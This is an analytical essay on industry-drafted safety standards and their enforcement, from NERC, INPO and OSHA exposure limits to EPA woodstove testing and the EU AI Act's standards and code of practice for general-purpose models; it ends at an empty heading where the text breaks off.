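Power companies depend on each other because a failure in one network can spread to the next. In 1968, after a huge blackout in the Northeast, they formed a council to write voluntary reliability standards. It is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). First and Faugust (2025) explain in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that NERC's early system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now supervises NERC.

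Peer pressure has limits because a company that cuts back fewer trees near its power lines keeps all the savings, while its neighbours share the cost of a blackout. In 1997 a panel set up by NERC recommended mandatory standards, partly because the industry was becoming more competitive. NERC agreed on draft legislation in 1999 with broad support from power companies, but Congress didn't pass it.

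On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched power lines, and operators had lacked the tools and training to see what was happening. The industry had already written relevant standards, but nobody could punish a company for ignoring them.

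Congress then passed NERC's text almost word for word as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act divides the work as follows:

1. NERC drafts a standard, normally with the approval of two-thirds of an industry ballot.
2. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its view of how the standard would affect competition.
3. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, or to change an existing one, and can set a deadline. It cannot write the text itself.
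4. Once FERC approves a standard, companies must obey it.

Regional bodies assess violations and NERC can impose penalties, which FERC may approve, change or send back. FERC can also impose penalties itself, and the 2005 Act allowed fines of up to $1 million. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over possible violations linked to a blackout in 2008. (CEPA, a think tank, has published a proposal to copy this arrangement for AI.)

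NERC's first batch contained 107 standards, most of them based on its old voluntary ones. In 2007 FERC approved 83, asked for more information about the other 24, and ordered changes to 56 of the 83. The approved versions became binding while NERC worked on the changes, so companies could not avoid regulation by drawing out the process.

FERC used this method often. By March 2016 it had issued 819 instructions about standards, and NERC had dealt with 773 of them. By 2025 FERC had sent back only three proposed standards, so counting only rejections would badly underestimate its influence.

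Some of the changes made standards easier to enforce. FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) called for a clear measure of compliance and warned NERC against compromises based on the "lowest common denominator". An oil industry representative later used the same phrase about API's standards. In 2012 FERC sent back a standard because its wording was "vague, unenforceable". The standard would have let companies plan to cut off some customers after a single failure.

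The number of standards eventually settled at around 100. In 2013 FERC let NERC drop 34 individual requirements, many of them about paperwork, and FERC later approved dozens more deletions. A longer rulebook would not necessarily have made the grid safer.

The main complaint about NERC is that it is slow. In 2007 it expected to develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but the average was 21.7 months. Three years after FERC's first big order, NERC had responded to only about 15% of its instructions. The companies complained that FERC was asking for too much at once and taking engineers away from their ordinary jobs.

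In 2010 FERC objected that companies could use their votes to delay or block a change it had ordered. It made NERC adopt a procedure that lets NERC's board, in such cases, hold another ballot that needs only 60% approval or have a draft prepared directly. The board first used this power in 2024, for a standard on solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which sometimes disconnect all at once after a minor fault.

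NERC failed much more seriously on cold weather. After a cold spell in 2011 disrupted power supplies in the Southwest, it began work on a standard but stopped because one of its committees had ranked extreme weather a low priority. It relied on voluntary guidelines instead. In 2019 a third of the generator owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021 a freeze centred on Texas led to the largest controlled power cuts in American history and hundreds of deaths. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June, ten years after the first warning.

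Throughout those ten years FERC had the power to order a standard, so NERC doesn't deserve all the blame. When NERC submitted a second set, FERC was more demanding. It objected that generator owners could declare themselves exempt, that they had five years to protect existing plants, and that plans to correct faults had no deadline.

The record on trees is better. No outage caused by trees spread across the grid between the 2005 Act and 2025. The worst, in 2007, affected about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust acknowledge that the better record could be due to the standards or to "sheer luck". The same organisation wrote the standards before and after the Act, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to have been the earlier problem.

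### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 frightened the nuclear industry. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. INPO rates each plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to these harsh, private reviews and the personal involvement of top executives, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment.

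Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called the system "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the fact that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the operators. Well-run companies therefore had a reason to press badly run ones to improve. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but Responsible Care did not inspect their plants or punish the companies that fell behind.

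The nuclear operators also share financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, operators across the country must contribute through what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls retrospective premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the NRC, argues that the plants therefore insure each other. He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is voluntary only in theory. However, the Act also caps the industry's liability, so the operators might not pay the full cost of a disaster.

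INPO also has a public regulator, the NRC, behind it. INPO can embarrass a chief executive in front of his peers, but only the NRC can order a plant to close. It did so at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Critics thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself was weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the Project On Government Oversight, found that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring anything of operators. If the report was right, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations may have drawn more support from the NRC's power to shut down plants than from its willingness to write new rules.

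American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Well-maintained plants break down less, so this probably reflects better management. But a plant can also run longer because its owner postpones maintenance, and the average rises when the worst plants close.

The United States may have avoided another meltdown partly by luck. POGO quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency saw about a 50–50 chance of another severe accident within 20 years. INPO's secrecy may encourage managers to speak more frankly to its inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking how strict its ratings are.

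### Cheit's comparisons of public and private standards

These three industries are famous partly because their systems seemed to work, so what they have in common may not explain their success. Suppose insurers closely monitor companies in 90% of industries but make no difference to safety. Three successful industries chosen at random would all have such insurers about 73% of the time (0.9³). To learn whether insurers matter, we would also need to know how often they were present in industries that failed, such as oil, where companies also buy insurance.

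Comparisons within one industry reduce this problem. NERC's standards were still voluntary in 2003 and did not prevent that year's blackout. ASME published a code for testing boilers in 1884, two decades before the Brockton explosion, but states did not yet enforce a common standard for building them. Other things also changed over those years, but both histories suggest that legal enforcement mattered more than who drafted the text.

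In *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), Ross Cheit compared government and private standards for the same four hazards. He called a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and its costs did not far exceed them.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions in grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association (NFPA): too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
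| Fires on aircraft | NFPA: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Committee run by the American Gas Association's laboratories: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |
| Fires from woodstoves | UL: reasonable | CPSC labelling rule: too strict |

The aircraft standard is the clearest case of a private standard that was stricter than the government's. The NFPA, a membership body that includes firefighters, manufacturers and insurers, called for more halon gas extinguishers and more crew training. The pilots' union was active on the NFPA's aviation committees, and one airline's representative came from the airline's safety department and sometimes took positions his superiors opposed. The committee never explicitly discussed costs, but apparently only foreign countries were interested in using the standard, so American airlines had little reason to fight it.

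The NFPA's grain standard was too lax. Grain dust can explode, and a thin layer on the floor can turn a small blast into a disaster. In 1977 alone, 31 explosions killed 65 people. The NFPA set strict technical requirements to prevent sparks, but left dust removal mostly to managers. Several companies required dust removal in their own grain elevators but strongly opposed an outside rule requiring it. After almost ten years of work, OSHA set a limit on how much dust could build up.

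The same private organisation therefore produced both one of the strictest standards Cheit studied and the most lenient. He found that engineers could often get their way on technical details, while companies resisted rules about how managers ran their businesses. Private bodies were also reluctant to protect people from their own mistakes. Long after Cheit wrote, UL relied on saw guards that users remove, which fits this pattern.

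Testing laboratories had more freedom than ordinary committees. In the 1980s, engineers at Underwriters Laboratories (UL) wrote its standards, and UL could use them without waiting for industry consensus. Many shops and building inspectors insisted on the UL label, so manufacturers had little choice but to comply. UL inspected these manufacturers at least four times a year. But it still needed their support, and by 2015 a ballot could block its staff's proposals, as happened with table saws.

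Unvented gas heaters show how much a government deadline can add. They can poison people with carbon monoxide while they sleep. The CPSC estimated as many as 70 deaths a year, though the industry disputed the figure. A sensor that shuts off the heater when oxygen runs low had been on sale in Europe since 1961, but the American private standard treated it as optional. Manufacturers feared they would be sued if a sensor failed, whereas the courts would probably blame the user if the heater had no sensor.

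The CPSC first planned to ban the heaters. After a European manufacturer presented its sensor at a hearing in 1978, the agency decided to require the device instead. The private committee then agreed to make the sensor mandatory, but only once the gas association decided that a suitable one was available, whereas the CPSC set a date.

The CPSC borrowed nearly all the technical content of its rule from the private standard, and later revoked the rule because that standard had come to require the sensor too. Several of the gas association's staff told Cheit privately that their laboratories would never have required the sensor without the CPSC.

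## Enforcement, updating and public access after adoption

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it wanted to protect workers quickly, so for two years it let the agency turn private consensus standards into law without inviting comments or holding hearings. In *Little-Known Secrets*, a guide for safety managers, Coble (2018) explains that Congress trusted these standards because experienced professionals had already written and reviewed them. OSHA began in 1971 and adopted several hundred of the standards. It soon found that it couldn't enforce parts of them, and it has never updated many of the others.

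### "Should" and "shall"

In November 1974 Nick Laboa, a skilled repairman at Kennecott Copper's smelter in Magna, Utah, hooked a plank to a tank to reach a leak more than 10 feet up. This makeshift scaffold had no guardrails, and he fell. OSHA cited the company under a rule that guardrails "shall be installed" on platforms higher than 10 feet, and an administrative judge fined it $350.

When OSHA adopted a private standard on guardrails, it changed "should" to "shall", which turned a recommendation into a requirement. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corporation* (1977), the Tenth Circuit held that the two-year shortcut for adopting private standards covered only what the private body had agreed to. The changed wording was a new rule that had to go through the full procedure, so Kennecott did not have to pay.

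OSHA did no better when it copied "should" unchanged, because most courts treated those clauses as advice. Adopting them could even make workers less safe, because it could protect employers who ignored the advice from a penalty under the 1970 Act's general duty clause. That clause lets OSHA act against recognised serious hazards that no specific rule covers. But according to OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984), the commission that hears employers' appeals had ruled that the agency could not use it where a "should" provision already dealt with the hazard.

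In 1984 OSHA revoked 153 provisions, nearly all of them advisory, along with the invalid guardrail rule. It had at first wanted to revoke 41 others, but kept them because they gave useful guidance or helped explain a binding rule, though it admitted it still couldn't enforce them. It also added a sentence to its regulations clarifying that it adopts only the mandatory provisions of the standards it incorporates. The eCFR's *Incorporation by reference* shows the same sentence in the construction rules today.

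Twelve of the 58 commenters wanted OSHA to turn the "shoulds" into "shalls" through a proper rulemaking. Phillips Petroleum, an oil company, backed a similar plan from OSHA's advisory committee, so not every company preferred the weaker wording. But a drafting committee that can't agree on a requirement can make it a recommendation instead, as API's fatigue committee did with open shifts. The published standard then appears to cover the hazard, and a reader who doesn't know the convention may think the law does too.

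Mandatory wording can fail as well. OSHA had also cited Kennecott under a rule that a ladder or other safe access to a scaffold "shall be provided". The company had ladders but didn't insist that its repairmen use them. The Tenth Circuit held that "provided" meant "made available", so Kennecott had complied. The drafters had required employers to supply safe access when they should have required them to make sure workers used it.

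### Old editions

Because incorporation covers a single edition, some of OSHA's rules still rely on standards from the 1950s and 1960s. When Coble wrote his guide in 2018, factories had to follow a trade association's 1965 pamphlet on handling compressed gas. Escape ladders on one type of lift had to meet a 1956 code, which cited a 1932 standard on railings and floor openings.

OSHA softens this by not penalising an employer who follows a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. That is sensible, but employers who don't want to keep up can still follow the old edition, even if the new one is stricter.

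Even removing a reference to a withdrawn standard can take decades. OSHA's rules cited a 1942 standard for drinking fountains that contained ten recommendations and no requirements. Its publisher withdrew it in 1972 and never replaced it. More than 30 years later, OSHA proposed in *Safety and health standards* to drop the reference, using a fast procedure meant for changes that nobody opposes. The US Chamber of Commerce then wrote that employers might still be relying on some of the old standards. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Withdraws Final Rule for National Consensus Standards* (2005), the Chamber did not want its letter to stop the change, but OSHA decided it had to start again. OSHA completed the change in September 2005, according to ISHN's *OSHA publishes final rule on consensus standards* (2005).

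### Limits on chemicals in workplace air

Outdated limits on toxic chemicals are more dangerous than an outdated drinking-fountain standard, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 425 chemical limits, mostly from existing rules for government contractors. Those rules relied on a 1968 list from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private, voluntary organisation despite its name. Its committee on "threshold limit values" recommended how much of each chemical workers could breathe.

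Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the committee's published reasons for its limits as of 1986. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the nearly 600 substances, and that for 15 of those the committee had cited nothing else. Companies had provided some of this information by telephone. Castleman and Ziem tried to obtain the material from the companies, the ACGIH and government files, but found written copies of far less than half.

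The committee had also let companies assess their own products. A Dow representative joined it in 1970 and a DuPont representative in 1972, and company representatives were mainly responsible for documenting the limits on many chemicals their employers sold. The ACGIH called them consultants and maintained that they did not officially vote. But the committee was made up of volunteers and had a budget of $30,000 a year, so it was poorly placed to challenge their analyses.

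Other scientists can't check the information that companies gave the committee by telephone, though it may have been accurate. The committee arguably had little choice but to rely on companies, because they held most of the data and no federal agency regulated hazards in most workplaces before 1971. Herbert Stokinger, the committee's chairman, had asked companies for their data for years and called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic".

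There is better evidence that some limits were too lax. When Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, left the committee in 1975, he complained that industry representatives often recommended limits well above those used in their own plants. Such a limit doesn't require the companies that proposed it to change anything, though it may restrain worse employers.

In 1967 the lead industry's leading medical expert, Robert Kehoe, privately urged the committee to drop its limits for two lead compounds used in gasoline, writing that he would not risk exposing a group of men to that much lead for any reason. The committee asked the industry for data instead. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to more than the limit had close to normal levels of lead in their urine. At a meeting over the next two days, the committee decided to raise one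 limit by a third and double the other.

OSHA's 1971 limits came from the 1968 list, so the work that Dow and DuPont representatives did in the 1970s could not have affected them. That work matters more for OSHA's later attempt to update its limits from the committee's newer lists. Roach and Rappaport (1990) raised a broader doubt in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, which re-examined the human studies that the committee had cited in 1976. They found 158 sets of data on both exposure and harm. The limits tracked the exposures measured in those studies more closely than the harm, which suggests that the committee had often set limits that factories could already meet.

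By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances through its full procedure. At that pace, it would have needed about 300 years to cover the 428 substances in the single rule it issued in January 1989. The rule lowered 212 limits, set 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. About 90% of the final limits were identical to the ACGIH's. OSHA considered only substances for which the ACGIH's limit was stricter than its own or for which OSHA had no limit, so it did not adopt the ACGIH's weaker limits for lead compounds. But it also left out 42 substances for which a federal research institute had recommended limits, because the ACGIH had not set any.

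Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged the rule. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, Judge Fay (1992) wrote for a federal appeals court that OSHA could deal with many chemicals at once and could use the ACGIH as a consultant. But the agency had to show that each chemical posed a significant risk at existing levels, and that each affected industry could meet the new limit. OSHA had not done so, and the court struck down all 428 limits.

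The court objected, for example, to how OSHA handled perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. The agency had compared the cost to dry cleaners with the profits of the whole personal-services sector, which includes barbers and funeral homes, so the burden on dry cleaners looked much smaller than it was. It hadn't examined the solvent's other main users at all. The union wanted a limit of perhaps 10 parts per million instead of OSHA's 25, while the industry said even 25 was impossible. The judges could not tell from OSHA's explanation who was right.

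The judges accepted that OSHA might have had no other practical way to update so many limits, but said that only Congress could change the law. In 1971 OSHA had been able to adopt hundreds of private limits without showing that any was adequate, but now it had to justify each replacement separately. NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards* reports that OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits from March 1993.

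ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reported that 95% of the agency's exposure limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. OSHA has since tightened its limits for silica and beryllium, but that barely alters the share. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, called the old limits "dangerously out of date". The agency had published stricter alternatives on its website, but in ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills* he described them as "strictly informational and enforcement neutral", meaning that OSHA would not penalise a company for ignoring them.

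States can tighten exposure limits on their own, as California proposed to do in November 2026 with a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026) reports that a state board expects the new limit to cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 in 1,000 to one in 1,000. In 1976, the ACGIH committee had published guidelines that kept the solvent off its list of animal carcinogens.

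### Testing woodstoves

A clear and current limit is of little use if nobody tests the product properly. The negotiated woodstove limits, which the EPA tightened in 2015, were specific enough to measure, but the EPA certifies stoves using results from laboratories that the manufacturers pay.

In 2021 a group of air pollution agencies from eight states examined these certificates and called the programme a "systemic failure". The group warned that replacing old stoves might bring no health benefit if the new ones were no cleaner (Energy News Network, *Report finds systemic failure in EPA wood stove tests*, 2021).

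The EPA's own Office of Inspector General largely agreed. Its 2023 report, *The EPA's Residential Wood Heater Program Does Not Provide Reasonable Assurance*, found that the 2015 standard was flawed and that the EPA had approved test methods that were unclear and too flexible. As a result, tests might be inaccurate, and some certified heaters might emit too much pollution.

The watchdog also complained that the tests did not reflect how people use stoves at home. The Alliance for Green Heat, which campaigns for cleaner wood heating, replied that nobody had ever meant them to. That is a fair defence of the laboratories, but neighbours still breathe the smoke from stoves as people actually use them. The reply also doesn't address the finding that the test methods were unclear.

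Laboratories that depend on manufacturers for business have the same reason to be lenient as the private inspectors McAllister studied. AI auditors paid by developers would have it too. But loose test methods may be a bigger problem here than who pays. If a method lets the tester choose how to stack the wood, a laboratory could try several arrangements and honestly report the cleanest result. Tighter methods or an EPA official at the test would help even if the manufacturer kept paying.

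According to the Alliance for Green Heat, the EPA has since reviewed the paperwork for every certified stove, asked scores of companies for missing information and required some to repeat their tests. *10 states plan to sue EPA over standards for residential wood-burning stoves* (2023) reported that ten states announced in July 2023 that they would sue over the testing programme and the agency's failure to review its limits on time. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) found that the agency was still not overseeing the programme properly. By then the EPA was acting on most of the 2023 recommendations, but the one to observe certification tests remained open.

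Competitors can do some of this checking. The Timberjay's *Investigation raps EPA's wood burner testing* describes a furnace manufacturer who read two rivals' test results and concluded that neither had met the standard. He had a commercial motive, but he knew what to look for and had access to the results.

### Paying to read the law

People who want to check a product against a private standard often have to buy the standard. Strauss (2013) pointed out in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* that a person who wanted to know which colours OSHA required on caution signs had to pay ANSI whatever it charged.

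*Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously* (Mendelson, 2015) found that the safety standard for infant slings cost $51.60 and that pipeline standards cost about $150 each. The free alternative was usually a reading room in Washington. A large pipeline company could easily pay these prices, but small businesses told the government that they could not afford to find out what the law required.

Mendelson was at least as concerned about the people a rule protects. A parent choosing a sling, or a family living near a pipeline, may want to know how much protection the standard gives and whether the company complies with it. They also have a right to comment before an agency adopts the standard. But the agency's notice generally summarises the private text without printing it, so a parent may have to pay $51.60 to read the standard before commenting, while the companies that helped to draft it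 already have a copy.

This makes it harder for public comment to correct a committee that industry dominates. It is also hard for outsiders to take part in drafting. API's application form asked for the applicant's company and warned that members would have to travel. The cheapest ASTM membership cost only $75 a year, so time and expertise probably keep out more people than the fee does. For the same reason, free access would not lead many parents to comment. It would be more useful to journalists, consumer groups and independent engineers, who could explain a standard's weaknesses to everyone else.

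Standards bodies, like Bremer, reply that sales of copies help pay for the drafting. Some now let people read incorporated standards free online. Mendelson doubts this is enough, because readers may first have to give up legal rights and the body can withdraw access at any time. When she looked for the infant sling standard in ASTM's online reading room in March 2015, it was missing.

Old editions can be especially hard to get, since publishers may stop selling a document that is still law. Coble found the 1965 compressed-gas pamphlet on a site run by Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit group that has posted hundreds of incorporated standards. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating and cooling engineers had sued the group for copyright infringement. A judge initially ruled for them and ordered the group to take down nine standards, but an appeals court sent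 the case back in 2018.

In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023) that posting standards incorporated into law for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. The judges also noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, yet the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis showing that this had harmed their sales. ASTM's sales had risen. Free access may have done little harm because engineers usually want the latest edition, while the law often cites an older one. This evidence weakens the argument that free access would ruin the drafters, but it is not conclusive, since many more customers might stop paying if free copies became easier to find and use.

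The ruling left copyright in these standards in place and did not require anyone to publish them. The Kluwer Copyright Blog noted that the court might have decided differently if a for-profit company had done the copying. ASTM soon sued such a company in Pennsylvania, UpCodes, which publishes building codes online and sells tools for using them. In October 2024 a federal judge refused to make UpCodes take ASTM's standards down while the case continued, finding that the company's fair-use defence would probably succeed. ASTM appealed.

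The standards bodies also turned to Congress. The Pro Codes Act would let them keep their copyright in a standard that becomes law, provided they let the public read it free online. In July 2024 a majority of the House voted for it, but not the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. Its supporters reintroduced it in 2025. The bill would give parents and people who live near pipelines a right to read the text, but it would also make it riskier for groups such as Public.Resource.Org to offer copies that people can download, search and share.

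## European AI standards and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device, and on the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Both sets of duties are broadly worded, and the EU has asked outsiders, including industry, to write the technical detail. European standards bodies are writing it for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a code of practice, with comments from companies and many others.

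### What a cited standard does

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, told the European Ombudsman that it asks a standards body for a standard, checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

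Suppose the law requires a hiring system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and a cited standard sets a test and a pass mark. A company whose system passes is presumed to meet the requirement. A company may use a different method, but it then has to show that its system is accurate enough. An American toddler-bed maker has no such choice, because the standard itself is law. Still, few AI companies would give up the presumption without a good reason, so a lax standard would in practice lower what the Act demands.

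Reviewers using the Commission's checklist for standards assess enforceability by asking whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another tester could reproduce the tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to every draft AI standard and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement, because it rested on a different idea of risk. OSHA checked far less in 1971, when it adopted pages of provisions worded with "should". But criticising an early draft is easier than rejecting a finished standard that companies are waiting for.

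### Who sits on the committee

The standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee that two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Their members are national standards organisations, which appoint the experts and cast the votes. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. In a report that January, it had classed 55% of the committee's 143 members as representing companies or consultancies and 9% as representing civil society. The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

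Both figures could be roughly right, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. For this reason, Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name the companies they represent. Outsiders cannot check who employs the experts, because the committee's online platform shows only which national organisation appointed each one, and the Commission holds no official data on their employers. In the United States, by contrast, ANSI requires committees to classify their members by interest.

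Civil society has more help here than the United Steelworkers had on API's fatigue committee. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups in standards work. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group, but it receives an average of only €366,000 a year for standards on all subjects. The environmental organisation seems mostly to monitor the AI work rather than take part in it. All four find the long procedures expensive.

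The Commission also argued that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to include companies' engineers in the drafting, but they give less support for letting those engineers decide how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject.

Outsiders have had trouble following the drafting. According to the AI Standards Hub, they used to need access to committee meetings, or had to piece together fragments of minutes, to get a clear picture. Public.Resource.Org, the group that fought ASTM in the American courts, won a case in the EU's Court of Justice in March 2024 that entitles the public to read standards that have become part of EU law. The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, though anyone can comment once a draft reaches the public enquiry stage.

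The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in November without finding maladministration. She examined the Commission's conduct, so the result doesn't show that the committee is balanced.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that they were due by August 2025 but would not be ready until 2026. In *What happened*, the standards blogger adamleonsmith blamed the delay on the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus on one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. If that is right, adding more consumer groups and academics, as critics wanted, might have improved the standards but delayed them further.

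In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the committee thought this could undermine consensus. A small group of already active experts is also likely to favour organisations that can pay someone to attend full-time.

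The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, then postponed companies' duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved them from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to governments that were slow to set up national authorities. A job applicant rejected by a badly tested system in early 2027 will therefore lack protections that the original Act would have given.

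*Article 41* lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only if it also expects no suitable standard to be ready for citation within a reasonable period. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

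In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) counted ten product laws that give the Commission a similar power, and thought the Commission was becoming more willing to use it. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications for AI and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also had to consult an Advisory Forum before using the power. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it appointed the forum only on 1 June 2026, two months before the duties were originally due to start.

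In the bargaining model, companies lost very little when the committee failed to finish, because the government didn't impose its own rule and the duties were postponed. Companies preparing for the original deadline had good reason to want the standards early, but a company in no hurry to comply had little reason to send more engineers. The delay could have happened without anyone stalling on purpose.

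### How independent chairs wrote the code

The code of practice had a firmer timetable. The duties for general-purpose models would start on 2 August 2025 whether or not a code existed. If the code was missing or inadequate by then, the Commission could write common rules itself.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts. Nearly a thousand participants, including model developers, academics and civil society groups, could comment. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

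The chairs made a concession on discrimination. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It partly reverses the change by also requiring them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But a developer can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, and an official would find that harder to dispute than a failure to assess one of the four required risks.

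Testing by outsiders fared better. The Act doesn't require it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but the third draft of the code did, with exceptions, and the final version kept the requirement. A developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or unless the developer can't find any evaluators. It must start looking for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer could set the qualifications so high that nobody meets them, but that would at least leave a record.

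The code is also more precise than the Act about when to report serious incidents. The Act requires developers to report them "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines that officials can easily check: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines apply to the initial report, and developers can add details later.

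Much of the rest was familiar to leading AI companies, which had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, assess severe risks and reduce them. CSIS finds the same basic measures in the European code and in Anthropic's own proposal for legislation. The code adds whistleblower protection, which the Seoul promises lacked, and a regulator who can ask whether companies did what they promised.

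However, the code leaves one of the hardest decisions to the companies. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to general conditions and the AI Office's scrutiny. In terms of the earlier cases, this is like requiring a factory to set its own dust limit, justify it and measure against it.

### Did companies have privileged access?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report on how the code was drafted. They found that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and questions typed into large online meetings. They thought this had helped the companies weaken the code.

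The AI Office had included the workshops in its published plan. The Act also gives developers a larger role than civil society, since the Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society may "support" the process. The chairs presented each draft as their own attempt to reconcile comments from every group. They also had a practical reason to talk to developers, because only developers could sign the code.

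Companies complained that the chairs had not listened enough. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. These complaints prove little on their own, because companies also complain about rules they have softened.

The drafts are better evidence of companies' influence. The change on discrimination was one developers wanted, and the chairs later reversed part of it. Outside testing and fixed reporting deadlines stayed in, although both cost developers money and reduced their control. The workshops probably gave companies more influence than other participants had, but not a veto.

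### Signatures and refusals

By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. A year later, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reported that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it.

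A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing brings less legal benefit than following a cited standard, because codes give no presumption of conformity. The regulation of July 2026 confirms this, though companies can rely on a code that has passed the Commission's assessment. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The code therefore remains voluntary, and its effect depends on how hard the AI Office presses companies that depart from it.

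### What difference the pen made

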